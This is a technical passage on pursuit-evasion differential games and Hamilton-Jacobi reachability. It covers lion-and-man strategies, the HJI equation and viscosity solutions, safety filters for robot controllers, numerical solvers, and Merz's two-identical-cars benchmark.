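The man's dashes must last an infinite time in total, while the squares of their lengths must have a finite sum. Lengths proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. In an arena of radius 1, a man who starts halfway out and makes dashes of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and so on never gets farther than 0.92 from the centre, and the lion never catches him.

This shows that the man has a winning strategy, but it does not immediately follow that the lion has none. Bollobás and colleagues found spaces in which both have one. One is a solid cylinder of radius 1 and height 1, in which each player can move at full speed horizontally and vertically at the same time. The man starts at the centre of the floor and the lion directly above him at the top. The lion catches him within one unit of time by copying his horizontal position while descending.

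If the lion starts by running right at full speed, however briefly, the man runs left. Otherwise the man runs right. Either way, he is no longer under the lion after half a unit of time, and from then on he uses Besicovitch's dashes. This strategy is non-anticipative because at any moment after the start, the man has already seen how the lion began.

Each strategy beats every path the opponent could take, but the two strategies cannot be played against each other. The lion goes right if the man does, and the man goes right only if the lion doesn't, so no pair of paths fits both rules. In a square with distance measured the same way, both players have winning strategies from any two different starting points.

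The paradox can arise only if reactions are instantaneous. Bollobás and colleagues prove that if one player has a winning strategy that always commits it to some action for a positive length of time, the other player has no winning strategy. Besicovitch's dashes commit the man in this way, so the lion has no winning strategy in the disc. *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (2017) uses the same result to rule out winning strategies for the lions in the games it studies.

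A positive capture radius removes the conflict in the cylinder. Suppose the lion copies the man's movements with a delay of 0.01. The man gets out from under it by only 0.01, so when the lion comes down to his level it is within 0.01 of him. If the capture radius is 0.02, the lion wins and the man no longer has a winning strategy, because he could only ever guarantee that the distance would not be exactly zero. More generally, the comparison with turn-taking games in *Lion and Man* implies that in chases of limited length, both players can have winning strategies only if the closest distance under best play equals the capture radius exactly, that is, where V = 0.

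In the disc, a positive capture radius can reverse the result, depending on its size and the time horizon. A lion that always runs straight at the man never touches him but gets arbitrarily close, so it eventually wins with any positive capture radius. *A uniform betweenness property in metric spaces* (2018) counts the game as a win for the lion if the distance tends to zero. Over a fixed time, however, the man can keep some positive distance from the lion, so he survives if the capture radius is small enough.

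### Policies that act in steps

A learned policy on a robot reads the state at intervals, takes some time to compute an action and holds that action until the next update. Standard reachability theory assumes that the controller reacts instantly and knows the state exactly. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) simulates a car that moves at 0.3 metres per second, with a disturbance of up to 0.03, and updates its steering every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. At the longest interval, the car can travel 13 centimetres between updates. It may be outside the tube at one update and inside it at the next, when even the best steering can no longer keep it safe. The paper therefore enlarges the tube to include every state from which the car could enter it within one interval, assuming that the car's own controller takes the worst possible action until the next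 update.

Delay matters most when the Isaacs condition fails. In the game with rate |u − d| − 1/4, even a short delay defeats the pursuer's strategy of copying the evader's input. If the delay is a tenth of a second, an evader that switches between 0 and 1 every tenth of a second always plays the opposite of the pursuer's input, and the margin rises by 0.75 per second. The pursuer would do better to hold d at 1/2 throughout. The value of −0.3 therefore describes a pursuer with no delay.

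When the dynamics split, short delays matter much less. In the turn-taking version of lion and man, each player runs for a time ε per turn, and changing who moves first changes the closest distance under optimal play by at most the distance one player covers in a turn. If the players run at 1 metre per second and each turn lasts a tenth of a second, that is 10 centimetres. This is small on a large field, but it can decide the outcome when the players start near the boundary of the tube.

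The way a tester trains the opponent can also give one side an information advantage. Bernhard cites a lemma by Berkovitz that against a fixed feedback policy, an opponent does as well with a plain input signal as with any feedback rule. An opponent who knows the policy can work out its next action from the state. In the game with rate |u − d| − 1/4, a pursuer that trains against a fixed, deterministic evader can learn to predict u from x and match it, which brings the smallest margin down to −0.3. An evader that trains against a fixed, deterministic pursuer can keep the margin at or above 0.2 from the same start. The same state therefore looks lost in the first test and safe in the second, even though neither player sees the other's current input.

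A tester therefore has to report how often each side observes the state, how long each side takes to act on what it observes, and whether it can see or predict the other side's current input. If the dynamics don't split, these details also determine whether V⁻, V⁺ or the randomised value is the right standard for judging the policy.

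## The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for the value

The backward recursion finds the value one time step at a time. As the steps shrink to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation that relates the slope of V across the state space to how fast V changes as the time to go increases. Hamilton and Jacobi studied equations of this type in mechanics, and Isaacs extended them to two opposing players.

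### Deriving the equation from a short step

The derivation uses the principle of optimality: however the first moments of a chase go, the best play afterwards is the best play from the state they lead to. Suppose τ seconds remain and each step of the recursion lasts a short time h. If h is so short that the margin barely changes and both inputs stay roughly constant, the state moves to about x + h f(x, u, d), and the recursion becomes

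$$V(\tau,x) \approx \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(\tau-h,\ x+h f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

The pursuer's minimum is inside the evader's maximum because the pursuer reacts to the evader, as in the lower value. Fisac and colleagues state the corresponding principle for reach-avoid games with moving targets and obstacles.

Where V is smooth, a first-order expansion gives

$$V(\tau-h,\ x+hf) \approx V(\tau,x) - h\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + h\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

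The gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable. Only the last term depends on the inputs, so the maximum and minimum apply to it alone and produce the Hamiltonian:

$$H(x,\nabla V) = \max_u \min_d\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

Putting this back and subtracting V from both sides leaves

$$0 \approx \min\Big\{\ell(x)-V,\ -h\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}-H\Big)\Big\}$$

The smaller of two numbers is zero when neither is negative and at least one is zero. Dividing the second number by h doesn't affect that, and neither does reversing both signs and taking the larger. In the limit of short steps, this gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation of the game:

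$$\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - H(x,\nabla V),\ \ V-\ell(x)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(0,x)=\ell(x)$$

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form and calls the two parts the differential branch and the obstacle branch. Neither branch may be positive, and at least one must be zero at every point.

The obstacle branch requires V ≤ ℓ, because the smallest margin from now on cannot exceed the present one. If V = ℓ, the margin under best play never falls below its present value. If V < ℓ, the smallest margin is still to come, and the differential branch, −∂V/∂τ + H, must be zero. This branch is the rate at which the value changes under best play as the clock runs down, so the value stays constant until the margin reaches its minimum.

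In the line game, the gap r changes at the rate u − d, with u between −2 and 2 and d between −3 and 3. The Hamiltonian is therefore H = 2|∂V/∂r| − 3|∂V/∂r| = −|∂V/∂r|. For |r| > τ, the value is V = |r| − τ − 1. Its slope in r is 1 or −1, so H = −1, which equals ∂V/∂τ. With the speeds swapped, H = |∂V/∂r| = 1 and V = ℓ, so the differential branch is −1 and the obstacle branch is zero.

### A pursuer who can stop the motion

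If the dynamics and the margin function don't change with time, the equation has a shorter form, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2005:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau} = \min\{0,\ H(x,\nabla V)\}, \qquad V(0,x)=\ell(x)$$

The derivation starts from a game that scores only the final margin, whose equation is ∂V/∂τ = H. In that game, an evader could be captured and still win by escaping afterward. To prevent this, the derivation lets the pursuer freeze the motion at any time. Freezing it when the margin is smallest makes that margin the final one. The equation then becomes ∂V/∂τ = min(H, 0), because the pursuer picks the lower of rate H, from continuing, and rate zero, from freezing.

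The two forms agree because extra time can only help the pursuer, so V never rises as τ grows. If V < ℓ, the differential branch gives ∂V/∂τ = H, which cannot be positive. If V = ℓ, the value has not yet fallen from its starting level, so ∂V/∂τ = 0 and H cannot be negative. In both cases ∂V/∂τ is the smaller of 0 and H.

The argument fails when the obstacle moves, because the obstacle keeps moving while the robot is frozen. A pursuer that can pause could also wait for the wind to change and then resume. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the form with two branches still works in such cases if ℓ and f may depend on time.

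An earlier version by Mitchell and colleagues applied the restriction only inside the capture region. The solution could then be discontinuous, which made it hard to compute accurately. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) gives discontinuous Hamiltonians as a reason for seeking a different formulation of reach-avoid games.

Printed versions of the equation differ in their signs and direction of time, and some combinations give the wrong value. If t runs forward and the game ends at t = 0, then t = −τ and the equation becomes ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0. *A Second-Order Reachable Sets Computation Scheme* (Molu, Abraham and Herbert, 2022) uses this form. *HJ-Gauss* prints the same formula but defines t as the time to go. Taken literally, that would make the value of the line game |r| + τ − 1, so two runners in contact would count as safe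 with more than a second left. Mitchell's 2020 benchmark paper puts a minus sign in front of the Hamiltonian but keeps the minimum with zero, where a maximum would fit. As printed, this equation would leave the value of the line game at |r| − 1 for every τ, even though the pursuer is faster. Testing a new program on the line game first would expose either mismatch.

### A wrong function that fits almost everywhere

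The derivation assumed that V is smooth, but value functions usually have kinks, often where a player's best choice switches from one side to the other. V has no gradient at a kink, so the equation has no ordinary meaning there. Requiring the equation to hold only where a function is smooth does not single out the value, because other functions can also meet that requirement.

In the line game, consider the function

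$$W(\tau,r) = |r| - \tau - 1$$

W has the correct initial value, W(0, r) = |r| − 1. Away from r = 0, both ∂W/∂τ and H are −1 and W never exceeds ℓ, so W satisfies the equation everywhere except at r = 0. But at τ = 4 and r = 0, W is −5, while the true value is −1. No chase can have a margin of −5, because the gap cannot be negative. W is also too low at every other r between −4 and 4 when τ = 4, even though it satisfies the equation there. A test of the equation at randomly chosen points would therefore find no error.

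W still has the right sign, since it is zero or negative in exactly the states that the pursuer wins. Other functions of this kind get the sign wrong too. Suppose a boat drifts towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can move sideways at up to 1 metre per second. The wall has a gap, but the gap is 20 centimetres too narrow, so every boat that reaches the wall crashes. Let x be the distance to the wall, y the sideways distance from the middle of the gap, and

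$$\ell(x,y) = -0.1 - |y| + 3|x|$$

There is no pursuer, and H = −∂V/∂x + |∂V/∂y|. If the boat has time to reach the wall, its true value is −0.1 − max(|y| − x, 0). But the function −0.1 − |y| + x also satisfies the equation for 0 < x < τ, except on the line y = 0, and it can be extended to all other states in the same way. For a boat one metre from the wall and in line with the gap, this false function gives 0.9, which would mean the boat is safe, while the true value is −0.1. The false function adds a metre for each metre the boat could move sideways, even when the boat is already in the middle and moving sideways can only make things worse.

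### Viscosity solutions and the comparison principle

Viscosity solutions exclude these false answers by testing kinks with smooth functions. A smooth function φ touches V from below at a point if the two are equal there and φ is nowhere larger nearby. A continuous V is a viscosity solution if it starts at ℓ and passes two tests for τ > 0:

- If φ touches V from below, then max{∂φ/∂τ − H(x, ∇φ), V − ℓ} ≥ 0 at that point.
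- If φ touches V from above, the same expression is at most 0.

Where V is smooth, φ must have the same slopes as V, so the two tests together give back the original equation. At a kink, they add a requirement. In the line game, φ = −τ − 1 touches W from below at r = 0. Since φ is flat in r, H = 0, while ∂φ/∂τ = −1 and W − ℓ = −τ. Both branches are negative, so W fails the first test. In the game, no movement can lower a value that is flat in every direction, so the value cannot keep falling as time is added. The true value passes because it is flat near r = 0 and stays at −1 there.

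The false function for the boat fails the second test. At y = 0, the function φ = −0.1 + x touches it from above and gives ∂φ/∂τ − H = 0 − (−1) = 1, which is positive.

Viscosity solutions get their name from another way of finding them. Adding a small diffusion term, (ε/2)ΔV, to the right-hand side of the equation for ∂V/∂τ smooths the kinks in V, much as viscosity smooths a flow. As ε goes to zero, the smoothed solution approaches the viscosity solution. *HJ-Gauss* quotes a bound by Crandall and Lions, who developed the theory, that the difference between the two solutions is at most a constant times √ε.

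A subsolution is a function that starts at or below ℓ and passes the test from above, and a supersolution is one that starts at or above ℓ and passes the test from below. The comparison principle states that a subsolution never lies above a supersolution. A viscosity solution is both, so if there were two, neither could lie above the other anywhere, and they would be equal. Hirsch and colleagues prove the comparison principle and uniqueness for a broad family of tasks. They also show that the value of the game is the unique solution, so subsolutions bound it from below and supersolutions from above.

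The principle also limits how far an approximate solution can exceed the true value. Let a smooth candidate V̂ start at ℓ and never exceed it, and suppose that ∂V̂/∂τ − H is at most δ at every point. Then V̂ − δτ is a subsolution, so V̂ can exceed the true value by at most δτ, as Givens and colleagues prove. This bound depends on the largest error in the equation, which can be large even when the average error is small.

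The boat example shows the difference. Rounding off the ridge of the false function at y = 0 makes it smooth there, but its slope across the ridge then passes through zero, where the equation error reaches 1. Rounding only within a narrow enough strip makes the average error as small as we like. The largest error is still 1, which allows the function to be 1 metre too high with one second to go. For the boat one metre from the wall, it is too high by almost exactly that much. A small average error therefore doesn't prove that a value is correct, which matters for methods that train a neural network to reduce the error at sampled points.

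### Reading the best actions from the gradient

A solution of the equation also gives each player a policy. In each state, the evader picks the u that attains the maximum in H, and the pursuer picks the d that attains the minimum. If the dynamics split into a part for each player, each can compute its choice from the gradient and the current state without knowing the other's choice.

For the two TurtleBots, the evader's steering rate changes only its own heading, θ. It enters the Hamiltonian in a single term,

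$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}\,u, \qquad -1.9 \le u \le 1.9$$

A linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. The evader should therefore turn at the full rate in one direction if the slope of the value in its heading is positive, and at the full rate in the other if it is negative. The pursuer follows the opposite rule, using the slope in its own heading. Control theorists call this switching between extremes bang-bang control. It occurs whenever an input enters the dynamics linearly and has its own upper and lower limits. A tiny change of state can reverse the steering because only the sign of the slope matters.

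Where the slope is zero, the rule does not determine the action. Sometimes every choice is equally good, as in the middle of the line game, where the value is already −1 and contact is unavoidable. In other games the slope stays at zero along a stretch of the run, and the best input there may lie between the extremes, such as driving straight ahead. At a kink there may be two best actions with no good action between them. For example, a driver heading for a post can pass it on the left or the right, but would hit it by averaging the two.

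An approximate value can therefore be accurate and still produce bad steering, because its slope may have the wrong sign. A TurtleBot that steers fully the wrong way loses value at a rate of 3.8|∂V/∂θ| compared with the correct action, where V is the true value. This loss is small near a smooth switch, where the true slope is close to zero, but it can be large where the approximation reverses a steep slope.

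The gradient of V is also useful in states that are still safe, because it shows which actions preserve the margin. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the minimum time to capture is the same in all of these states, so its gradient there is zero.

### Overriding a controller only when necessary

An evader that always follows the gradient may be safe but useless, since its only aim is to protect the margin. A safety filter lets another controller do the actual work and overrides it only near the boundary of the tube. With a threshold c > 0, the rule is:

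$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{task}}(x) & \text{if } V(\tau,x) > c\\[2pt] u^*(x) & \text{if } V(\tau,x) \le c \end{cases}$$

Here u_task is the working controller's action and u* is the evader's best action according to V. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because it doesn't change the controller's action in any state whose value is above the threshold.

The override works because of the differential branch. While the evader uses u*, the value changes along the run at the rate

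$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau} + \nabla V\cdot f(x,u^*,d)\ \ge\ -\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}+H\ \ge\ 0$$

for every permitted d, so no pursuer can lower it any further. Take the evader from the line game that starts with a value of 0.5 and loses 2 metres of it per second by standing still. If its task controller does stand still and c = 0.2, the filter takes over after 0.15 seconds. From then on, the evader runs at full speed, the value stays at 0.2 and the chase ends with a margin of 20 centimetres.

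This argument requires τ to decrease as the game is played. A robot that works all day has no fixed end time, so its filter typically uses V for one long horizon and never reduces τ. The first term in the rate then disappears, and the value can fall at up to |∂V/∂τ| even under the best action. The guarantee holds only if V has stopped changing with τ. In the line game with a faster evader, V never changes with τ, and the filter works indefinitely. With a slower evader, V keeps falling as τ grows until it is −1 at every gap, and no filter can keep the evader safe forever.

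In practice, the threshold has to be above zero because the robot takes time to react and V is rarely exact. A higher threshold allows for longer delays and larger errors in V but interrupts the task more often.

### Solving the equation on a grid

Only a few games have a formula for V. The standard numerical approach, a level-set method, stores V at the points of a grid over the state space. It starts with V = ℓ and increases the time to go in steps. At each step, it estimates the gradient from neighbouring points, computes H, and adds min{0, H} times the step length to V. The boundary of the tube is the surface where V = 0, which usually runs between grid points and is found by interpolation.

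At a kink, the slopes on the two sides differ, and the scheme has to combine them correctly. For the line game, with grid points one metre apart and steps of one second, a suitable rule replaces each value with the smallest of itself and its two neighbours. At r = 0 the starting value is −1 and both neighbours are 0, so it stays at −1. At r = 5 the value falls from 4 to 0 in four steps. Both results are exact. A scheme that used only the slope on the right would subtract 1 at r = 0 at every step and reach −5 instead of −1 after four steps. Designers of these methods therefore have to prove that their schemes converge to the viscosity solution.

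Exact solutions can also be used to test numerical solvers. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, measured the errors of a level-set program on two- and three-dimensional problems whose exact solutions have kinks. Mitchell and colleagues explain that because V is continuous, interpolation can locate the boundary of the tube to within less than one grid cell, whereas using the minimum time to capture limits the precision to about one cell. Refining the grid instead is slow, since halving the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the running time by at least eight.

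The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) lists ready-made solvers among this approach's main practical advantages, but these solvers work only for small problems. A grid with M points in each of n dimensions has Mⁿ cells. With 100 points per dimension, a game with three state variables needs a million cells, or 8 megabytes at eight bytes each. A game with six needs 10¹² cells, or 8 terabytes for a single copy of V. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that problems with up to three dimensions could be solved fast enough for interactive work, and that those with four or five were slow but feasible. Graphics processors have since cut the running time but not the number of cells.

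Reformulating the game can help more than faster hardware. Two vehicles on an open plane have six coordinates, but if only their relative position decides who wins, three relative coordinates are enough. Some larger systems split into independent parts that a program can solve separately without losing accuracy. If a game allows neither simplification, the solver has to represent V with something other than a grid.

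### Random samples in place of the grid

*HJ-Gauss*, published in 2026, estimates V from random samples instead of storing it on a grid. It starts from the smoothed equation with diffusion ε. In the special case where the Hamiltonian is half the squared length of the gradient and enters the equation with a minus sign, a change of variables turns the smoothed equation into the heat equation, whose solution is an average over a bell curve. The value at a state x is then

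$$V(\tau,x) = -\frac{1}{c}\,\log\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-c\,\ell(y)}\big]$$

where c = 1/ε and y is a random point drawn from a normal distribution centred on x with variance ετ in each coordinate. The exponential gives the most weight to samples with small margins, so the result is a softened minimum of the margin near x.

Pursuit games don't have such a Hamiltonian. The method replaces the game's Hamiltonian with a quadratic one chosen to match it locally, so c depends on the gradient of the unknown V. The method starts with a guess for V, computes c, averages the samples with c held fixed, and repeats with the new V. With N samples, the memory grows as N times n instead of Mⁿ.

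The experimenters compared the results with solutions computed on a grid with 45 points per dimension for two games in three dimensions, one between two rockets and one between two vehicles with limited turning. They used ε = 0.08 and 14,000 or 20,000 samples per round, and repeated each calculation 30 times with new random numbers. For the rockets, the root-mean-square error was 9% to 10% of the size of the solution at each of three relative headings. For the vehicles, it was 2.4% at a relative heading of zero and 13% at plus or minus 90 degrees.

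The largest pointwise errors averaged between 0.70 and 1.35 in games with a capture radius of 1.5. They occurred near the boundary of the tube, where an error is most likely to change the predicted winner. More samples would not remove them, because repeating the calculation leads to the solution of the substitute equation rather than the original. Averaging all 30 runs still left a significant difference from the grid solution.

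The grid was also much faster in three dimensions, taking 1.3 seconds for 91,125 points, while the sampling method took 129.4 seconds for 15,625. The paper itself recommends grids for problems with up to four dimensions.

The paper's main evidence for sampling is a game with 14 pursuing rockets and one evader. Each of the 15 players has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes 45 dimensions, and a grid with 101 points in each dimension would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. The sampling method used 7.2 megabytes and took about 13 seconds. By the last round, the estimates were changing by less than 0.1% on average. The paper describes this as showing scalability, "not certified accuracy", because there is no grid solution to compare with.

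The small changes between rounds are also weak evidence of accuracy because almost all of the test states were easy. They came from random positions across a region 200 feet wide, and few were near the boundary of the tube. Over the one-second horizon that the paper gives for its pursuit games, rockets with speeds of 1 and 2 feet per second can close at most 3 feet. A pursuer therefore has to start within 4.5 feet of the evader to capture it, and only about 2% of random states have any pursuer that close.

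The paper's largest example simulates an attack on nearly 100,000 starlings. The program solved a separate game with four state variables for each of six flocks, then looked up the value for each bird, so it did not have to solve an equation in hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

The paper also notes that reducing ε brings the smoothed equation closer to the true one, but the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with 1/ε. For the games tested, this number is too large to be practical, although far fewer samples gave stable results. The method may also struggle with bang-bang control, because c can then change abruptly from one state to the next. The paper still lists games between vehicles with limited turning as suited to the method, although Mitchell points out that bang-bang steering is optimal in one such game.

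For safety decisions, the paper proposes calling a state safe only if its computed value exceeds a bound E on the total error, losing only if the value is below −E, and undetermined otherwise. With E = 1.35, the largest average error in the comparisons, a state would be undetermined unless the magnitude of its computed value was nearly as large as the capture radius.

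## The game of two identical cars, whose solution is known

The chase between two identical cars on an open plane has a known solution, unlike the 45-dimensional rocket game. Merz published the solution in 1972 in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*. Mitchell proposed the game as a benchmark in 2020 because few programs for computing backward reachable tubes could handle two opposing inputs. The game is often called Air3D, as it is in *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020).

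### The view from the evader's car

Each car drives at a constant speed and can turn only at a limited rate, a model known as a Dubins car. On an open plane, only the position and heading of one car relative to the other matter. Mitchell places the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis. Then x₁ is the distance by which the pursuer is ahead of the evader, x₂ is its distance to the left, and x₃ is its heading relative to the evader's, measured counterclockwise. The evader chooses its turning rate ωₑ and the pursuer chooses ωₚ, both between −ω and ω. The relative heading changes at the difference between the two turning rates:

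$$\dot{x}_3 = \omega_p - \omega_e$$

If the evader's speed is vₑ and the pursuer's is vₚ, the other two equations of motion, for the relative position, are

$$\dot{x}_1 = v_p\cos x_3 - v_e + x_2\,\omega_e, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = v_p\sin x_3 - x_1\,\omega_e$$

The terms ωₑx₂ and −ωₑx₁ appear because the axes turn with the evader. When the evader turns left, a pursuer straight ahead of it appears to move right.

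The pursuer wins if it comes within the capture radius β, whatever the headings. The margin function is therefore

$$\ell(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}-\beta$$

In the three-dimensional state space, the captured states form a solid cylinder around the x₃ axis.

Only the ratio of the capture radius to the tightest turning radius affects the shape of the solution. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (Wang and Wu, 2023) uses cars with a speed of 0.75 metres per second, a maximum turning rate of 3 radians per second and a capture radius of 0.25 metres. Their tightest turning radius is also 0.25 metres, so the ratio is 1. Both radii are 5 units in an aircraft example in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles* (Mitchell, 2001), so the two games have the same tube apart from scale.

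### The Hamiltonian and two quick checks

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the slopes of the value in the three coordinates. Multiplying them by the equations of motion and collecting the terms for each input gives

$$p\cdot f = p_1(-v_e+v_p\cos x_3)+p_2v_p\sin x_3+\omega_e(p_1x_2-p_2x_1-p_3)+\omega_p p_3$$

Each input appears in a term of its own, so the Isaacs condition holds. The evader makes its term as large as possible and the pursuer makes its term as small as possible, which gives

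$$H=-p_1v_e+p_1v_p\cos x_3+p_2v_p\sin x_3+\omega|p_1x_2-p_2x_1-p_3|-\omega|p_3|$$

Two cars with unit speeds face each other two units apart, so x = (2, 0, π). When the time to go is zero, V equals ℓ, and its gradient at this state is (1, 0, 0). Both turning terms are zero, which leaves H = −1 − 1 = −2, the negative of the closing speed. As the time to go increases from zero, V at this state initially falls at a rate of 2 per unit of time.

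The turning terms vanish because steering directly changes a car's heading, not its position. At the first instant, the distance shrinks at a rate that depends only on the present headings. Steering affects this rate only once the headings have changed. In the equation, the gradient of V acquires a component p₃ as the time to go increases, and the turning terms then become nonzero.

For the same reason, the head-on check cannot detect a mistake in the turning terms. A second check, at the same state with p = (0, 1, 0) and ω = 1, should give H = 2. Bansal and Tomlin print the evader's turning term with a minus sign, which would give −2 and mean that the evader steers into danger. Their pursuer term also has the wrong sign and lacks the absolute value. Mitchell's benchmark paper has the right turning terms in its general formula, apart from a minus sign in front of the whole Hamiltonian, but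 its version for unit speeds has p₂x₂ in place of p₂x₁, which would give 0 in this check.

### A head-on start, solved with ruler and compass

The head-on case shows how Merz's solution works. Both cars have speed 1 and turning radius 1, so a car at full lock turns one radian per unit of time. The cars face each other at a distance D of at least 2, and the evader turns hard to one side. The pursuer turns towards the same side of the field until it points along a tangent to the evader's turning circle, then drives straight along that tangent.

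The centres of the two turning circles are also D apart, and the line touches both circles as it crosses between them. The pursuer therefore turns through an angle a with sin a = 2/D, and the line between the two circles has length √(D² − 4). The cars began by facing opposite ways and rotate in opposite directions, so they face the same way once the evader has turned through π − a. By then the pursuer has spent a units of time turning and π − 2a driving along the line. The gap that remains is

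$$m(D)=\sqrt{D^2-4}-\pi+2\arcsin(2/D)$$

From then on the evader drives straight, and the gap stays the same. If enough time remains, the value at the head-on state is m(D) − β.

Suppose the capture radius is 0.5. From D = 3, the smallest gap m(D) is 0.55 and the evader just escapes, but from D = 2.9 it is 0.48 and the pursuer wins. The boundary is at D = 2.93. We have to find this value numerically because m(D) = 0.5 can't be solved for D algebraically.

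The formula also applies to the two TurtleBots, which are identical cars of this kind. Their capture radius of 36 centimetres is 1.37 times their turning radius. If the edges of the floor don't affect the chase, the pursuer can force capture from a head-on start at any distance up to about 1.05 metres. At that distance the chase takes 1.4 seconds, well within the three-second horizon.

Merz's game has no time limit, so any comparison with his result must account for the solver's time horizon. For Wang and Wu's cars, capture from the farthest head-on start takes about 0.85 seconds. A solver with a shorter horizon should find a smaller tube, and a tester who compared it with Merz's solution would count correct answers as false-safe errors.

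### How Merz built the barrier

The barrier is the part of the tube's boundary that does not lie on the capture cylinder. Buzikov and Galyaev (2023), in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, describe it as semipermeable, meaning that the evader can keep the state from entering the tube and the pursuer can keep it from leaving. This agrees with the equation for the value. With unlimited time, V no longer changes with τ, and on the barrier V is below ℓ, so the differential branch requires H = 0 wherever V is smooth.

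Merz worked backwards from the end of the chase. On the capture cylinder, where the separation equals the capture radius, the gap is shrinking in some states and growing in others, and steering cannot change this at the moment of contact. The gap is momentarily constant when the cars have the same heading or headings that mirror each other about the line joining them. Paths on the barrier end in these states, with the separation falling to the capture radius but no further.

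From each such contact, Merz ran the equations of motion backwards with both inputs fixed. He needed only three combinations of steering and their mirror images: the cars turn in opposite directions, both turn in the same direction, or the pursuer drives straight while the evader turns. Because the inputs are constant, the position at every moment has an explicit formula involving sines and cosines. Each path he needed consists of one or two segments with constant steering. In the head-on example, the cars first turn in opposite directions, and then the pursuer drives straight.

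The way the backward paths fit together is easiest to see in a slice through the state space at one relative heading. In such a slice, the boundary of the tube consists of half the capture circle and two smooth curves that start at the ends of the half circle and meet at a point. States on one curve belong to chases in which the evader turns left, and states on the other to chases in which it turns right. Because the two cars are equally fast, an evader with the same heading as the pursuer can escape by copying its steering, so the slice for equal headings is just the capture circle. For opposite headings, the slice looks like a Gothic arch. With β = 0.5, its straight sides run up to a distance of 2 and its tip is at 2.93.

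The backward paths have to stop where they meet. Merz noticed that if he followed one far enough, he reached states from which the evader could get away by turning the other way, although he could not detect this change from the equations along the path. Isaacs had found the same thing in the homicidal chauffeur game. Beyond the meeting point, the path is still a possible chase, but the evader is no longer playing well, so Merz discarded that part.

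That meeting point, which Mitchell calls the crossover point, must be found numerically. The two paths that start there must agree in both position coordinates, which gives two equations for two unknown durations, and the durations appear both inside and outside the sines and cosines. Each side also has two possible kinds of path, and Merz does not explain how he chose among the four pairings. In a 2001 report, Mitchell tried them in turn until one gave durations and a contact angle that were physically possible, and one always did. With β = 0.5, three of the four pairings occur, each over its own range of headings.

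Mitchell calls the solution "almost analytic" for this reason. A standard root-finder gives the crossover points to nearly machine precision, and every other point on the barrier has an explicit formula. The program that accompanies the benchmark can generate any number of boundary points.

Buzikov and Galyaev later replaced the trial and error with conditions that determine in advance where each piece of the surface ends. They also found a critical capture radius above which the barrier has a different form from the one in Merz's example, so his pattern of pieces may not apply when the capture radius changes.

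A single barrier shows who wins from each state, but not by how much. Barriers for different capture radii give the margin, because increasing the radius lowers V by the same amount at every state. For example, the barrier for a radius of 0.7 passes through all the states with V = 0.2 in the game with radius 0.5, except those on the capture cylinder of radius 0.7. Computing barriers for many radii therefore gives the long-horizon value of any state from which the cars will get closer under best play. Where they are already as close as they will get, V equals ℓ.

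### What makes the game a hard test

The game has only three state variables, which is few enough to solve it on a grid. Its tube is not convex, so a state between two losing states may be safe. Mitchell gives an example for β = 0.5. The evader loses if the pursuer is 0.5 ahead with the same heading, because that already counts as capture. It also loses if the pursuer is 2.9 ahead and coming straight at it. One sixth of the way from the first state to the second, the pursuer is 0.9 ahead and the two cars' headings differ by 30 degrees, and from there the evader can escape. A method that represents the tube by a single convex shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, must therefore misclassify some states.

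The crossover points form a crease along the surface, where the value has no single gradient. The evader's best steering switches there from full left to full right. A smooth approximation tends to round off the crease, and shifting the crease slightly reverses the evader's action in nearby states. Mitchell's 2001 report recommends including the crossover points when measuring errors, since the largest errors are likely to occur there.

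A state on the crease also has two optimal continuations. In the head-on case they are mirror images, but at other headings they can differ in length and in the order of the turns. With β = 0.5 and a relative heading of −150 degrees, the two paths separate and later arrive at the same point of contact. At −90 degrees they end at different points. Algorithms that fix the two ends of a path and search for the best route between them can find one route and miss the other, so Mitchell expects them to have trouble with the game. He also doubts that sampling can replace a full solution, because densely sampling all combinations of the two players' inputs from every start is not feasible.

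Headings cause a separate difficulty because they are periodic. Relative headings of 179 and −179 degrees differ by only two degrees, but they lie at opposite ends of the interval programs usually use. A program that ignores this may give two nearly identical situations very different values. Head-on encounters, where the tube reaches farthest ahead of the evader, lie exactly where the ends of the interval meet. The solution also has a mirror symmetry, in that reversing the signs of x₂ and x₃ leaves V unchanged. A tester can use this to detect some errors without knowing the true answer.

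The Hamiltonian also determines the steering. The evader turns fully left if p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃ is positive and fully right if it is negative, while the pursuer turns left if p₃ is negative and right if it is positive. This is bang-bang control, except that in Merz's solution the pursuer drives straight along what he calls a universal surface, where p₃ stays at zero. In the head-on chase from 2.93, it drives straight for 1.64 of the 2.39 time units. If p₃ is computed from an approximate value function, it will rarely be exactly zero there, so a pursuer that follows only its sign may swerve left and right instead of driving straight.

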